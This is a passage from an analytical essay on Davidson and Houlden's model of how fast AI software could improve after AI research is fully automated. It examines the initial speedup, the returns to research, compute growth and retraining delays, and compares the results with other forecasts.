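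## How the starting speedup and the returns parameter set the size of the explosion

If a company reaches full automation as Davidson and Houlden define it, four numbers determine how software improves in their simulation: the initial speedup f, the returns parameter r, the parallel-labour exponent p, and the distance to the effective limit. Based on their estimates of these numbers, they conclude that software improvements alone would then have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

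Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Six years of progress at the recent rate would raise effective compute a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden use a guess by Greenblatt to translate that into a company going from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

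### Deriving the doubling rule

The rule for how long each doubling takes follows from the growth equations. Replacing labour with software, to which it is proportional, and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = K × S^(λα − β)

K combines the constants with the fixed stock of compute. Each doubling of software multiplies this rate by 2^(λα − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long. Writing λα as p and β as p/r gives the rule:

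next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The sign of the exponent depends on whether r is above or below 1, and p affects only how much the doubling time changes. If p is 0.3, each doubling takes 89% as long as the previous one when r is 2.4, 97% when r is 1.2, and 115% when r is 0.6.

Forethought's March 2025 analysis left out the duplication penalty, which in effect set p to 1. With p at 1, an r of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last. With p at 0.3 and the same r, each doubling takes only 9% longer. A low p therefore keeps progress close to its starting pace for longer, whether r is above or below 1.

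### What f changes

Since the first doubling takes 3 months divided by f, the later dates follow from the ratios:

time to complete n doublings = (3 months / f) × (1 + m₁ + m₁m₂ + …)

Each m is the ratio between one doubling time and the one before. The sum in the second bracket has n terms and depends on r, p and the limit, but not on f. Doubling f therefore halves the time needed to reach any level of software and doubles the pace of progress at every level, including the peak pace. It doesn't change whether progress accelerates or how good software has become when progress is fastest. In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson notes that doubling the company's compute would have a similar effect to doubling f.

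If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the bracket would add up to about 29 even with infinitely many doublings. Software would become infinitely good a little under four years after full automation if f were 2, 11 months after if f were 8, and less than three months after if f were 32.

The effective limit prevents this, because r falls with each doubling of software and drops below 1 well before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. If r starts at 2.4, it falls to 1 after 58% of the distance. A higher starting r therefore makes progress accelerate faster and for longer.

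Every run with a positive r approaches the limit, even if it would take millions of years to get close. The size of an explosion is therefore only meaningful as the amount of progress within a stated time, and f strongly affects that amount.

### How 1.4 became 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training these systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, which Epoch measured by the number of researchers. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, according to Forethought. Five adjustments then lead from this figure to a median r of 1.2 at full automation:

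| Adjustment | Calculation | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

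The first adjustment converts a gain in training efficiency into an equally useful increase in the number of copies of the AI. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a model with twice the effective compute and run that model with about 30% less compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that these two gains together are as useful as 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

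The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements. Epoch found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of ability and found a doubling every 16 months. Part of the faster progress probably came from methods that worked only on larger hardware and so could not have been tried before. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have no new methods of this kind to try.

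The last adjustment is based on the assumption that r falls steadily to zero over about ten orders of magnitude of software progress. At Epoch's estimated pace, training algorithms will improve by about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by three tenths.

The adjustments largely cancel out, but each is large enough to change the result. If more capable models were worth no more than the efficiency gain itself, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. Without the hardware adjustment, r would be 2.1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, in which every doubling is equally likely. This gives r about a 58% chance of being above 1.

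Davidson later tested the assumption about more capable models. The median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes a researcher about four times as productive. A separate calculation gave a factor of only 2.2, using the *AI 2027* survey of how much more top researchers achieve and Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to turn a weaker expert into a stronger one. In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson concluded that they might have given capability too much weight, though 2.2 also seemed too low because it made doubling training compute worth less than doubling the number of copies.

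One reader doubted that greater ability can be converted into a number of extra researchers, because perhaps no number of ordinary researchers working in parallel could match a month of work by a superintelligent one. Davidson replied that the model only needs to compare a small rise in ability with an increase in the number of researchers. If a small rise in ability and a tripling of researchers each make progress 1.5 times as fast, the simulation assumes that every further rise of that size helps equally. Assuming that tripling the number of copies would keep helping forever is absurd, but less so if most of the "copies" stand for greater ability. Davidson hopes that the two unrealistic assumptions, that ability can be counted as extra copies and that extra copies always keep helping, roughly cancel. They cancel only if intelligence keeps bringing the same gains far above the human range,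 and there is no data on that.

Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training on existing text, and that AI researchers can't find another source like the internet. Davidson called the model's neglect of data one of its biggest weaknesses. AI would have to create its own training material, for example by building practice environments or doing tasks and recording the results. That could be slower than collecting web pages, but it could also be faster, because web pages are poorly suited to teaching AI to do real work.

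### Evidence on r beyond image recognition

Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software vary widely. Forethought lists central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Language models are the closest match to the AI in question, and Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates gives Ho and Whitfill's central value for them as 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 3.2. Those figures come from a period when compute was growing, so they need some of the same downward adjustments.

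Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running costs alone, which avoids the speculative step of converting ability into copies. They again start from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency usually makes a model cheaper to run by a smaller factor. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as training a small model to imitate a large one, or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

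The 2026 data lie at the bottom of that range, with Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns on efficiency at 1.07. Its most direct source tracks the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The compute needed to reach that score fell about 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Using only this rate with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff would give an r of 1.36. Tadepalli pools the rate with three estimates based on training, which lowers it, because the running costs come from few models over a short time.

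The full range of efficiency progress in Tadepalli's simulations, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.3. The newer data therefore support a median r near 1 but hardly narrow the range. They also cover different periods, since the staff figures go back to late 2022 and the main efficiency figures start in 2024.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate the effective limit by using human learning as a halfway point. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

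Human learning could also be more efficient. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. DeepMind's research on the language model Chinchilla suggests training a model on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. If this applied to brains, a smaller system trained on far more data could perform as well with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Brains may well follow a different rule, so Davidson and Houlden estimate the gain at one to five orders of magnitude. They add gains for better data and better learning algorithms, many based on guesses by people they interviewed.

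These gains beyond human learning add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10, partly because some gains may be counted twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress, with every value in the range equally likely.

How far software can improve is the least certain of the main inputs. For example, Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. One reader asked why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million, and Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded. He then reran the simulation with the upper limit on gains beyond human learning raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the paper, he reported that the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage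 points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

One reason they had given for caution about a distant limit was that Epoch had found no gain in training efficiency much larger than a hundredfold. A reader replied that Epoch measured how little compute researchers needed to reproduce an old model, such as GPT-2, whereas the limit concerns how good a model they could train with a fixed amount of compute, which may leave much more room for improvement. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument.

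### Nine runs of the simulation

The simulation also requires knowing how many software doublings make up a year of AI progress. Software recently doubled every 3 months and accounted for half of all progress, so a full year of progress from software alone takes 8 doublings.

A footnote in Davidson and Houlden's paper uses a different figure, 4 doublings a year, to convert the distance to the limit. But those are doublings of effective compute, each of which they value at about two software doublings, so the figures agree. If the 4 referred to software, even the most distant limit would leave room for only 8 years of progress, and none of their simulations could have reached 10 years. The 11-year limit in the middle of their range is therefore 88 software doublings away.

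(The 4 is itself rounded up. Four doublings are a sixteenfold increase, while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. An exact conversion of 11 orders of magnitude would give 73 doublings of software, or about 9 years of progress at the assumed pace. The share of simulations with room for ten years of progress would fall from 60% to 40%.)

The table shows how many years of AI progress occur in the first year after full automation. It follows the published procedure, with p set to 0.3 and the limit 88 doublings away.

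| | f = 2 | f = 8 | f = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| r = 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| r = 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

In the middle run, which uses the median value of every input, software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace. It speeds up for a little under five months, peaks at about 1.3 times its starting pace, and returns to that starting pace after nine months. Without feedback, the same starting speedup would have given the company exactly 4 years of progress, and the feedback adds only 0.4 years.

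After that, progress slows quickly. The company has made 6 years of progress a little over two years after full automation, but the seventh year of progress takes almost four more years and the eighth another 35. In practice, it never comes close to the limit, which matters in this run mainly because it determines how quickly r falls.

The choice of f therefore matters a lot if r is close to 1. At the median values of the other inputs, an f of 5 gives 3.1 years of progress in the first year, the growth formula's value of 15 gives 5.8, and Greenblatt's 20 gives 6.2. Each further increase in f adds less because a faster start makes returns fall sooner.

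When r is 2.4, feedback causes most of the speedup. Progress peaks at nearly 60 times its starting rate, and with an f of 8 the company makes ten years of progress in under six months. Raising f from 8 to 32 barely changes the first year's total progress, because software is already close to the limit.

A low f mostly delays such an explosion. With f at 2 and r at 2.4, the first year brings only 2.3 years of progress, but the twelve months that begin half a year after full automation bring about 9. Davidson and Houlden count the progress in any one-year period, so a run like this can still qualify as a large explosion despite its slow start. The slow start would still give everyone outside the company several more months to notice what was happening.

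### The chance of three years or ten

Davidson and Houlden turn their ranges into probabilities by drawing the inputs at random many times and running the simulation for each set. They draw p from a log-uniform distribution between 0.15 and 0.6, and the distributions of f and r are also log-uniform.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 41% |
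| At least 10 years | 17% | 12% |

Allowing for the time needed to retrain models changes these figures by at most two percentage points.

The chance of making three years of progress within one year depends on both f and r. With p and the limit at their median values, that much progress requires an r of about 1.5 if f is 2, about 1.0 if f is 8, and about 0.7 if f is 32. Averaged over the range of f, r is high enough about 58% of the time, which is close to the result of the full simulation. So a company that started fast enough could make three years of progress in one year even if its progress slowed from the first day.

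Ten years of progress requires both strong returns and a distant limit. With f at 8 and the limit at its median, r has to be at least 2.2. The full model gives a 17% chance of ten years of progress, and one reader examined this result by changing one part of the model at a time. Removing the limit raised the chance to about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. Setting r to 3.6 in every run also raised it to about 60%, the chance that the limit is at least ten years away. Keeping r at its starting value until software hit the limit gave 33%, close to the product of those two chances. The gradual fall in r lowers the chance from 33% to 17%. Changing f moved the result by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

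The straight-line decline in r is a guess, for which Davidson and Houlden give no evidence. If returns stayed high until software was near the limit, the chance of ten years of progress would be closer to 33%. Davidson gives more attention to the possibility that returns fall early. Ten years of progress would require efficiency to improve by about ten orders of magnitude, comparable to the greatest gains ever made in computing hardware. In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 along the way even if it started above 1, especially if a shortage of experiments became more serious as AI labour grew.

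Davidson and Houlden forecast a slower explosion than *AI 2027* does. The *AI 2027* scenario takes eight months to get from AI roughly at the level of full automation to AI far better than any human researcher, a gap they estimate at about six years of progress. They give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the one in that scenario. But the two forecasts differ by less than the uncertainty in either one, since a single adjustment to the returns parameter, r, can turn a brief burst of progress into something close to the *AI 2027* scenario.

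### Inputs that should move together

The simulations draw f, r and p independently, so a run may combine a high f with a low p. In the growth equations, however, all three depend on the labour exponent, α, and the duplication penalty, λ. If full automation multiplies research labour by 900, for example, f is 900^p. If research labour matters more relative to experiments than the median values assume, the initial speedup, f, is larger, the pace of progress changes more with each doubling, and r is higher.

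Davidson and Houlden defend drawing r and p separately because their best evidence concerns r itself. Suppose the historical record shows that r is 2. If p then turns out to be higher than expected, β must also be higher to keep r at 2. A high p is therefore a reason to revise β but not r. They accept that a more sophisticated method is possible but doubt it would change the results much, because they are far more uncertain about the values of the inputs than about how to combine them.

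This is a reasonable answer for p and r, but it doesn't cover f. It also assumes that r can be measured directly from historical data. In the past, researchers and compute grew at about the same rate, so the ratio of software growth to labour growth equals λ/β. For a company with fixed compute, r is that ratio multiplied by α, so uncertainty about α affects r as well as f and p.

The next table shows how much this matters for the first year's progress as α varies, with λ held at 0.6, β at 0.25 and the limit at 88 doublings. The last three columns give years of AI progress when only f changes with α, when f and p change, and when all three do.

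| α | f | p | r | Only f changes | f and p change | All three change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 17.4 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

Linking f to p makes little difference, because p has only a weak effect when r is near 1. Linking r to them as well widens the gap between the low and high cases from about 4 years of progress to more than 7. If the simulation drew α and λ first and calculated the other inputs from them, very small and very large explosions would probably become more likely. The chance of at least three years of progress would change less, since it is already close to 50%.

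The link also shows that Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is inconsistent with their growth equations. They lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for the end of compute growth. With α at 0.5, the equations would require halving it to 2 if compute had been growing as fast as labour. The remaining adjustments would then bring r to about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

They give two reasons for the smaller cut. The most important experiments are the near-frontier ones, whose number hasn't grown with compute, and improvements made after the main training run depend less on experiments. Both may be right. But if the number of important experiments has stayed the same while software kept improving, researchers have been making progress mainly by thinking harder about each one. That would be a reason to use a higher α throughout the model, and so a higher f. Keeping α at 0.5 for the initial speedup would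 be a reason to consider an r below 1 too.

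## What the speedup is worth if returns are below one

An r below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion, but software progress would still become several times faster on the day of full automation. Davidson and Houlden's range for r implies a 42% chance that r is below 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives only about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep progress accelerating. If software improvements alone aren't enough, the value of the initial speedup depends largely on whether the company keeps adding chips.

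### How the jump fades on a fixed stock of chips

With r at 0.6 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 15% longer than the one before. The table follows a company that starts with an f of 8. It leaves out the effective limit, which makes little difference this early.

| Time after full automation | Pace of software progress, relative to 2020–2024 | Doublings completed |
|---|---|---|
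| First day | 8 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 5 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 16 |

Software doubles about 12 times in the first year, compared with 4 times at the old pace and 32 times if the initial pace had lasted. Before automation, a year of AI progress was equivalent to eight doublings, half from software and half from new chips. The company therefore makes about 1.5 years of progress in the first year, instead of 4. In the second year, software doubles about 4 more times, as it did before automation. Since the company no longer gets progress from new chips, its overall progress is half as fast as before.

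If the AI workforce had stayed at its first-day size, software would have doubled only 7 times in the first year instead of 12. The feedback therefore adds 5 doublings, though it is too weak to stop progress from slowing.

The effect of a bigger jump on the pace of progress fades. With an f of 32, the company starts four times as fast as with the smaller jump, but a year later its software is improving at 1.7 times the old pace instead of 1.5, because it has used up more of the available ideas. By then its software is also about 9 doublings better, and it keeps that lead.

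The same is true of growth models in general. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, its rate equals the return to research multiplied by the growth rate of research inputs. The number of researchers doesn't appear in this formula, so multiplying the workforce by 900 once can't raise the steady rate. For a lasting rise, the inputs have to keep growing faster than before. Tadepalli likewise points out that a research population of fixed size can't sustain exponential progress.

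Chan and colleagues argue that automation could bring a substantial speedup because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they were ten times slower. Davidson and Houlden's growth formula also implies a large slowdown. Progress would be half as fast with a tenth of the researchers, and a third as fast if all of today's researchers thought at a tenth of their present speed. Like the comparison with SlowCorp, this is a reason to expect a large speedup, but it doesn't show how long the speedup would last. Chan and colleagues describe both the size and the duration of any speedup as uncertain.

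### When the company keeps adding chips

Companies will probably keep buying chips after they automate research. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates what full automation would be worth if compute for training and running AI kept growing at a constant exponential rate and r stayed below 1.

The speedup then has two causes. First, the research workforce grows faster. Human researchers have to be hired and trained, while a company of AIs can add researchers whenever it gets more chips, and can also use the chips to train more capable ones. Second, better software increases the amount of research labour, and this feedback adds to the effect of every new chip.

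The calculator has five inputs:

- g_L is the growth rate of the human research workforce today.
- g_C is the growth rate of compute, before and after automation.
- γ measures how much more productive AI researchers become when the company trains them with more compute.
- α is labour's share in software research.
- r_cog is the returns parameter for research labour, the same quantity as r.

Research labour grows at a rate of g_L before automation and γ × g_C afterwards. (If γ covers only the researchers' ability, the growing number of copies should add another g_C.) The growth equations then give the speedup in software progress:

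speedup = [αγg_C + (1 − α)g_C] / [αg_L + (1 − α)g_C] × 1/(1 − r)

The fraction compares the growth of research inputs after automation with their growth before it. The last term comes from the feedback. Suppose new chips allow enough extra research to improve software by 1%. The better software supplies more labour, which improves software by another r%, then r²%, and so on. If r is 0.6, the total improvement is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5%. The feedback therefore makes steady progress 2.5 times as fast but doesn't make it accelerate.

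With quick best guesses for the inputs, Davidson gets a software speedup of 3.3. New chips still contribute their usual half of AI progress, so overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1, times as fast.

Published growth rates give a similar result. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. The next table uses annual growth factors of 2.5 for staff and 3.3 for compute, equal weights for labour and experiments, and the assumption that AI research labour grows as fast as compute (γ = 1).

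| r | Effect of feedback, 1/(1 − r) | Speedup in software progress | Speedup in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23 | 12 |

If AI researchers also became more capable, so that research labour grew twice as fast as compute, the speedup in software progress at an r of 0.6 would be 4.2 instead of 2.8.

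The exact value of r matters far more. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the speedup by a fifth, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the speedup. Each round of feedback is r times as large as the one before, so when r is close to 1 the rounds hardly shrink and their sum becomes very large. Existing evidence is not precise enough to distinguish an r of 0.8 from one of 0.9. Tadepalli's median for the weaker of the two returns to AI progress is 0.99, and putting that number into the formula would make the effect of feedback a factor of 100.

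A company is unlikely to reach such large speedups in full, because the formula gives the pace at which progress eventually settles. At an r of 0.95, with an initial speedup of 8, it would have reached only about two thirds of that pace after a year. Returns could fall, or compute growth could slow, before it got much further. Whether r is just below or just above 1 therefore matters less in practice than in the equations, and the two cases would look almost the same over the first year or two.

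### Faster than what

The calculator compares AI research with human research at the same returns. Progress in that human baseline may not match the recent pace, and the difference depends on why returns (r) are low.

Ideas may have become much harder to find. The fading jump in the first table assumes this, because an r of 0.6 with a p of 0.3 requires a β of 0.5, twice Davidson and Houlden's middle value. At those returns, a growing human staff with a growing stock of chips would double software fewer than 2 times a year, compared with 4 in recent years. Full automation would make this 2.8 times as fast, but only 1.3 times the recent pace. A company that started at 8 times the recent pace would slow to 2.2 times the recent pace after a year, compared with 1.5 on a fixed stock of chips, and would gradually settle at 1.3.

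Alternatively, r could be low because research depends mostly on experiments. If β keeps its middle value of 0.25 and α is 0.25 instead of 0.5, r is again 0.6. Without automation, people would keep improving software at about the recent pace, since most of their progress would come from new chips. Full automation would raise that to about 2.6 times the recent pace for as long as compute kept growing. But 900 times the labour would be less useful, so the initial speedup would be only 2.8 and would barely fade.

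If r is 0.6, the initial jump can therefore be large but bring little lasting benefit, or be small but last. A company that measured only its pace in the first weeks after full automation could easily misjudge the following years.

### Greenblatt's case for a large speedup

Davidson built the calculator in response to Greenblatt's argument that full automation will speed up progress greatly even if r is below 1. Greenblatt expects a one-time gain from the sudden abundance of research labour. He also expects additional compute to bring higher returns than it does today, because after full automation it will run AI researchers as well as experiments.

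The second part of the argument depends on how little companies have gained from hiring. Greenblatt estimates that AI companies have recently tripled their staff each year while their compute grew fourfold. New employees need training, and the supply of excellent researchers is limited, so he thinks this hiring helps only about as much as doubling the workforce would if the new staff were equally good and needed no training. After applying a penalty for working in parallel, he estimates that such a doubling helps no more than making the existing staff 1.3 times as fast.

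Greenblatt thinks compute loses much less of its value. When a reader asked why four times as many chips should be nearly as good as chips that are four times as fast, he replied that AI training is easy to divide among many chips. Running a model is harder to divide, but four times the compute can still make it at least twice as fast. He thinks the fourfold increase is worth a little more than a threefold gain in speed, and concludes that compute has driven most recent progress, mainly by allowing more experiments.

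If hiring has added so little, a workforce that grows with compute would be a large improvement. With Greenblatt's growth rates, equal weights and an r of 0.6, Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of 2.8 for the speedup if tripling the staff triples useful labour, and 3.3 if it only doubles useful labour. (The further reduction to 1.3 also affects parallel AI copies, so it shouldn't be applied to people alone.) Even if hiring had contributed nothing, the speedup would be 5.

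The argument also depends on labour being valuable. Hiring may have contributed little because companies couldn't find enough good people, as Greenblatt suggests, or because more researchers don't help much when experiments are scarce. Both explanations would look the same in the historical record, but only the first is a reason to expect a large gain from AI researchers.

### A run that just misses an explosion

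Greenblatt also looked at a run of the AI Futures Model that barely fails to produce an explosion. By an explosion, he means acceleration that lasts long enough to produce, for example, four years of progress in one year. In this run, AI advances by a little over two years of progress in the year after it matches the best human researchers. By the end of that year, it is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task that people can do remotely.

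METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) attributes such late acceleration in the AI Futures Model to superhuman research taste. Over the year in Greenblatt's example, the speedup in software progress from AI rises from 24 times to 270 times. These multipliers are much larger than the two years of progress might suggest because they compare AI with people working without it at the same date, who would by then make very little progress.

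The two years are close to the speedup of 2.1 from Davidson's calculator, and to the 2.5 years that Greenblatt got from Davidson and Houlden's model by measuring the initial speedup against the AI of eight months earlier. But the calculator gives a steady pace that could last for years, while the other two figures cover only the first year and include the one-time gain.

Greenblatt considers two years an underestimate. But a reader suggested trusting the AI Futures Model more than Davidson and Houlden's on this question, because it represents in more detail how a shortage of experiments limits the value of extra labour. If that shortage is severe, it would reduce the one-time gain more than any other part of the forecast.

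Another reader asked what the new AI researchers would do to speed up progress so much. To get more from the same chips, they would have to choose better experiments than people do, but AI that had only just matched human researchers would have no better taste. The reader thought taste comes almost entirely from experience with similar experiments, which AI could gain no faster than the chips allowed. The reader saw two possible ways around this. AI programmers could reduce the compute that experiments need, and an AI could learn from the records of every experiment at the company, while human teams lose information when they pass results to one another. Greenblatt referred the reader to Davidson and Houlden's paper and the AI Futures Model. Neither resolves the question, because their estimates of the value of labour and taste rely on people's judgements.

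### If compute growth slows or speeds up

Greenblatt cautions that compute may be growing much more slowly than now by the time AI automates research. This might not change the one-time gain much, but new chips would bring less benefit, and any speedup would apply to a slower underlying pace. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints.

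*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks AI can complete if there were no software explosion. In its model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, and task length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too.

Davidson's calculator produces the same relationship in a different way. After full automation, the company's chips supply both its labour and its experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the steady rate of software progress. The software speedup would fall from 3.3 to about 1.65 relative to today. The chips' contribution to AI progress would also halve, so overall progress would be about 1.1 times as fast as today instead of 2.1. A slowdown in chip purchases could therefore cancel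 almost all of the lasting speedup over today's pace, though progress would be slower still without automation.

Compute could also grow faster than the calculator assumes. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. AI could also help design and build chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that r is about 4 for chip technology, and they add together the returns from different feedback loops. They estimate the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots also take over chip production. These figures don't account for deliberate human efforts to slow AI down.

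Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of several connected areas of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. An r below 1 for software alone could therefore delay an explosion by several years without preventing it. During those years, the pace of AI progress would depend largely on how quickly companies could get more chips.

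## Whether training time lets the speedup feed back

In the equations behind these forecasts, every improvement in software immediately adds to the AI research workforce. But many improvements are better ways of training a model, and they add nothing to the workforce until the company has trained a new one. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading training run at about three months. If the initial pace held, software would double eight times during one run with an f of 8, when the first doubling takes about 11 days, and 32 times with an f of 32.

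### Improvements that need no new model

A company can use some improvements almost immediately, such as better prompts, better tools for the AI, or redesigned scaffolding. It can also make the model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, removing connections that matter little, or saving intermediate results so that an agent doesn't process the same text twice. Fine-tuning takes some training, but far less than building a new model.

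These gains shorten the wait but probably couldn't sustain an explosion. Davidson and Houlden estimate an r of 1 to 2 from running costs alone. About 1 of that comes from more efficient training, which helps only when the company trains another model. The other techniques add at most 1, which is too little for progress to accelerate.

Ord similarly expects the gains from an AI agent redesigning its own scaffold to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. The agent could redesign the scaffold in seconds and then repeat the process, but scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

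### Spending better software on shorter training

Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of f already allows for the time needed to train new models. That is plausible for the part based on interviews, because the researchers interviewed judged how fast AI as a whole would improve. But the growth formula that gives a speedup of 15 has no term for training time.

Leaving out training time could make a large difference. Suppose a company spends nine months on research for each new model and three months training it. If research becomes eight times as fast but training still takes three months, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to about four. The company then produces models of the same quality only about three times as fast. It could speed this up further by continuing its research during the training run or by shortening the run.

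Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after the initial jump, and in one variant the company shortens its training runs as progress speeds up. A company with a more efficient training method can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in less time. They assume that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the company halves the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times. Five is their rough figure for an explosion with an r of about 2.5. At their median r of 1.2, the number rises from 20 to 21.

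The rule for doubling times becomes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(e/(1 + |e|)), where e = p(1/r − 1)

Here |e| is the size of e, ignoring its sign. When progress is accelerating, e is negative. A value of −0.2 means that the pace doubles after five software doublings, and the new rule changes it to −0.167, which means six. When progress is slowing, e is positive, and the rule makes the slowdown gentler because the company can let its training runs get longer again. (An intermediate step in the paper has a sign error that would turn the five doublings into four. The final formula has the right sign, although it prints λ instead of p.)

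This change hardly affects the forecast. The chance of ten years of AI progress within one year is 19% with retraining and 17% without it. It seems odd that a delay would raise the chance, but some of the difference may be random, since Davidson and Houlden give 18% elsewhere for the simulation without retraining. The rest is probably because progress slows more gently with retraining. With r at 2.4, f at 8 and the other inputs at their medians, the new rule lowers the peak from nearly 60 times the starting pace to about 36 times, but the company makes 10.7 years of progress in the first year instead of 10.3 because it loses less speed as it approaches the effective limit on software.

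Halving the training time also seems to require more than one doubling of software. To train an equally good model in half the time, a company needs to double its training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden themselves count as two doublings of software. Five doublings would then become seven, so the pace would take about 40% longer to double, instead of 20%. This would still not stop an acceleration.

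It is less clear that training runs could become short enough. If they shortened in proportion to the initial speedup, a three-month run would last 11 days at an f of 8. In the simulation with median inputs, the pace never rises much above its starting level, so runs would only have to shrink a little more, to about nine days. With r at 2.4, they would have to last less than eight hours at the peak. So for the median forecast, the main question is whether the company can shorten runs from three months to 11 days by the time it automates its research.

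### If the first training run is still long

Forethought examined this question in March 2025 with two simple spreadsheet models. In both, AI has just automated all research, and training algorithms double in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one model, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, the company spends half its compute on research and half on continually training its AI, and the AI becomes more productive only as total effective training grows.

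That total grows slowly at first. After a 100-day initial run, another 60 days of training raises it by only about 60%, even though each operation is by then worth four times as much. Most of what the AI has learned still comes from the older, less efficient training.

The table gives the months until the AI's capabilities become infinite, which is possible because these models have no effective limit. The first column shows how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, ignoring retraining.

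| Software doublings | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

(The case with 1.5 doublings also assumes a faster start, which accounts for some of its lead.)

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Some of this delay may come from having less compute rather than from waiting for training, because the company that retrains has only half as much compute for research, which could double the time by itself.

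Even so, the delay is much larger than the 20% implied by turning five doublings into six. Forethought attributes the gap to different assumptions about how automation arrives. The 20% figure is based on AI speeding up research gradually, with the company shortening its training runs along the way. In the spreadsheets, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while training runs are still long. Under that assumption, an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

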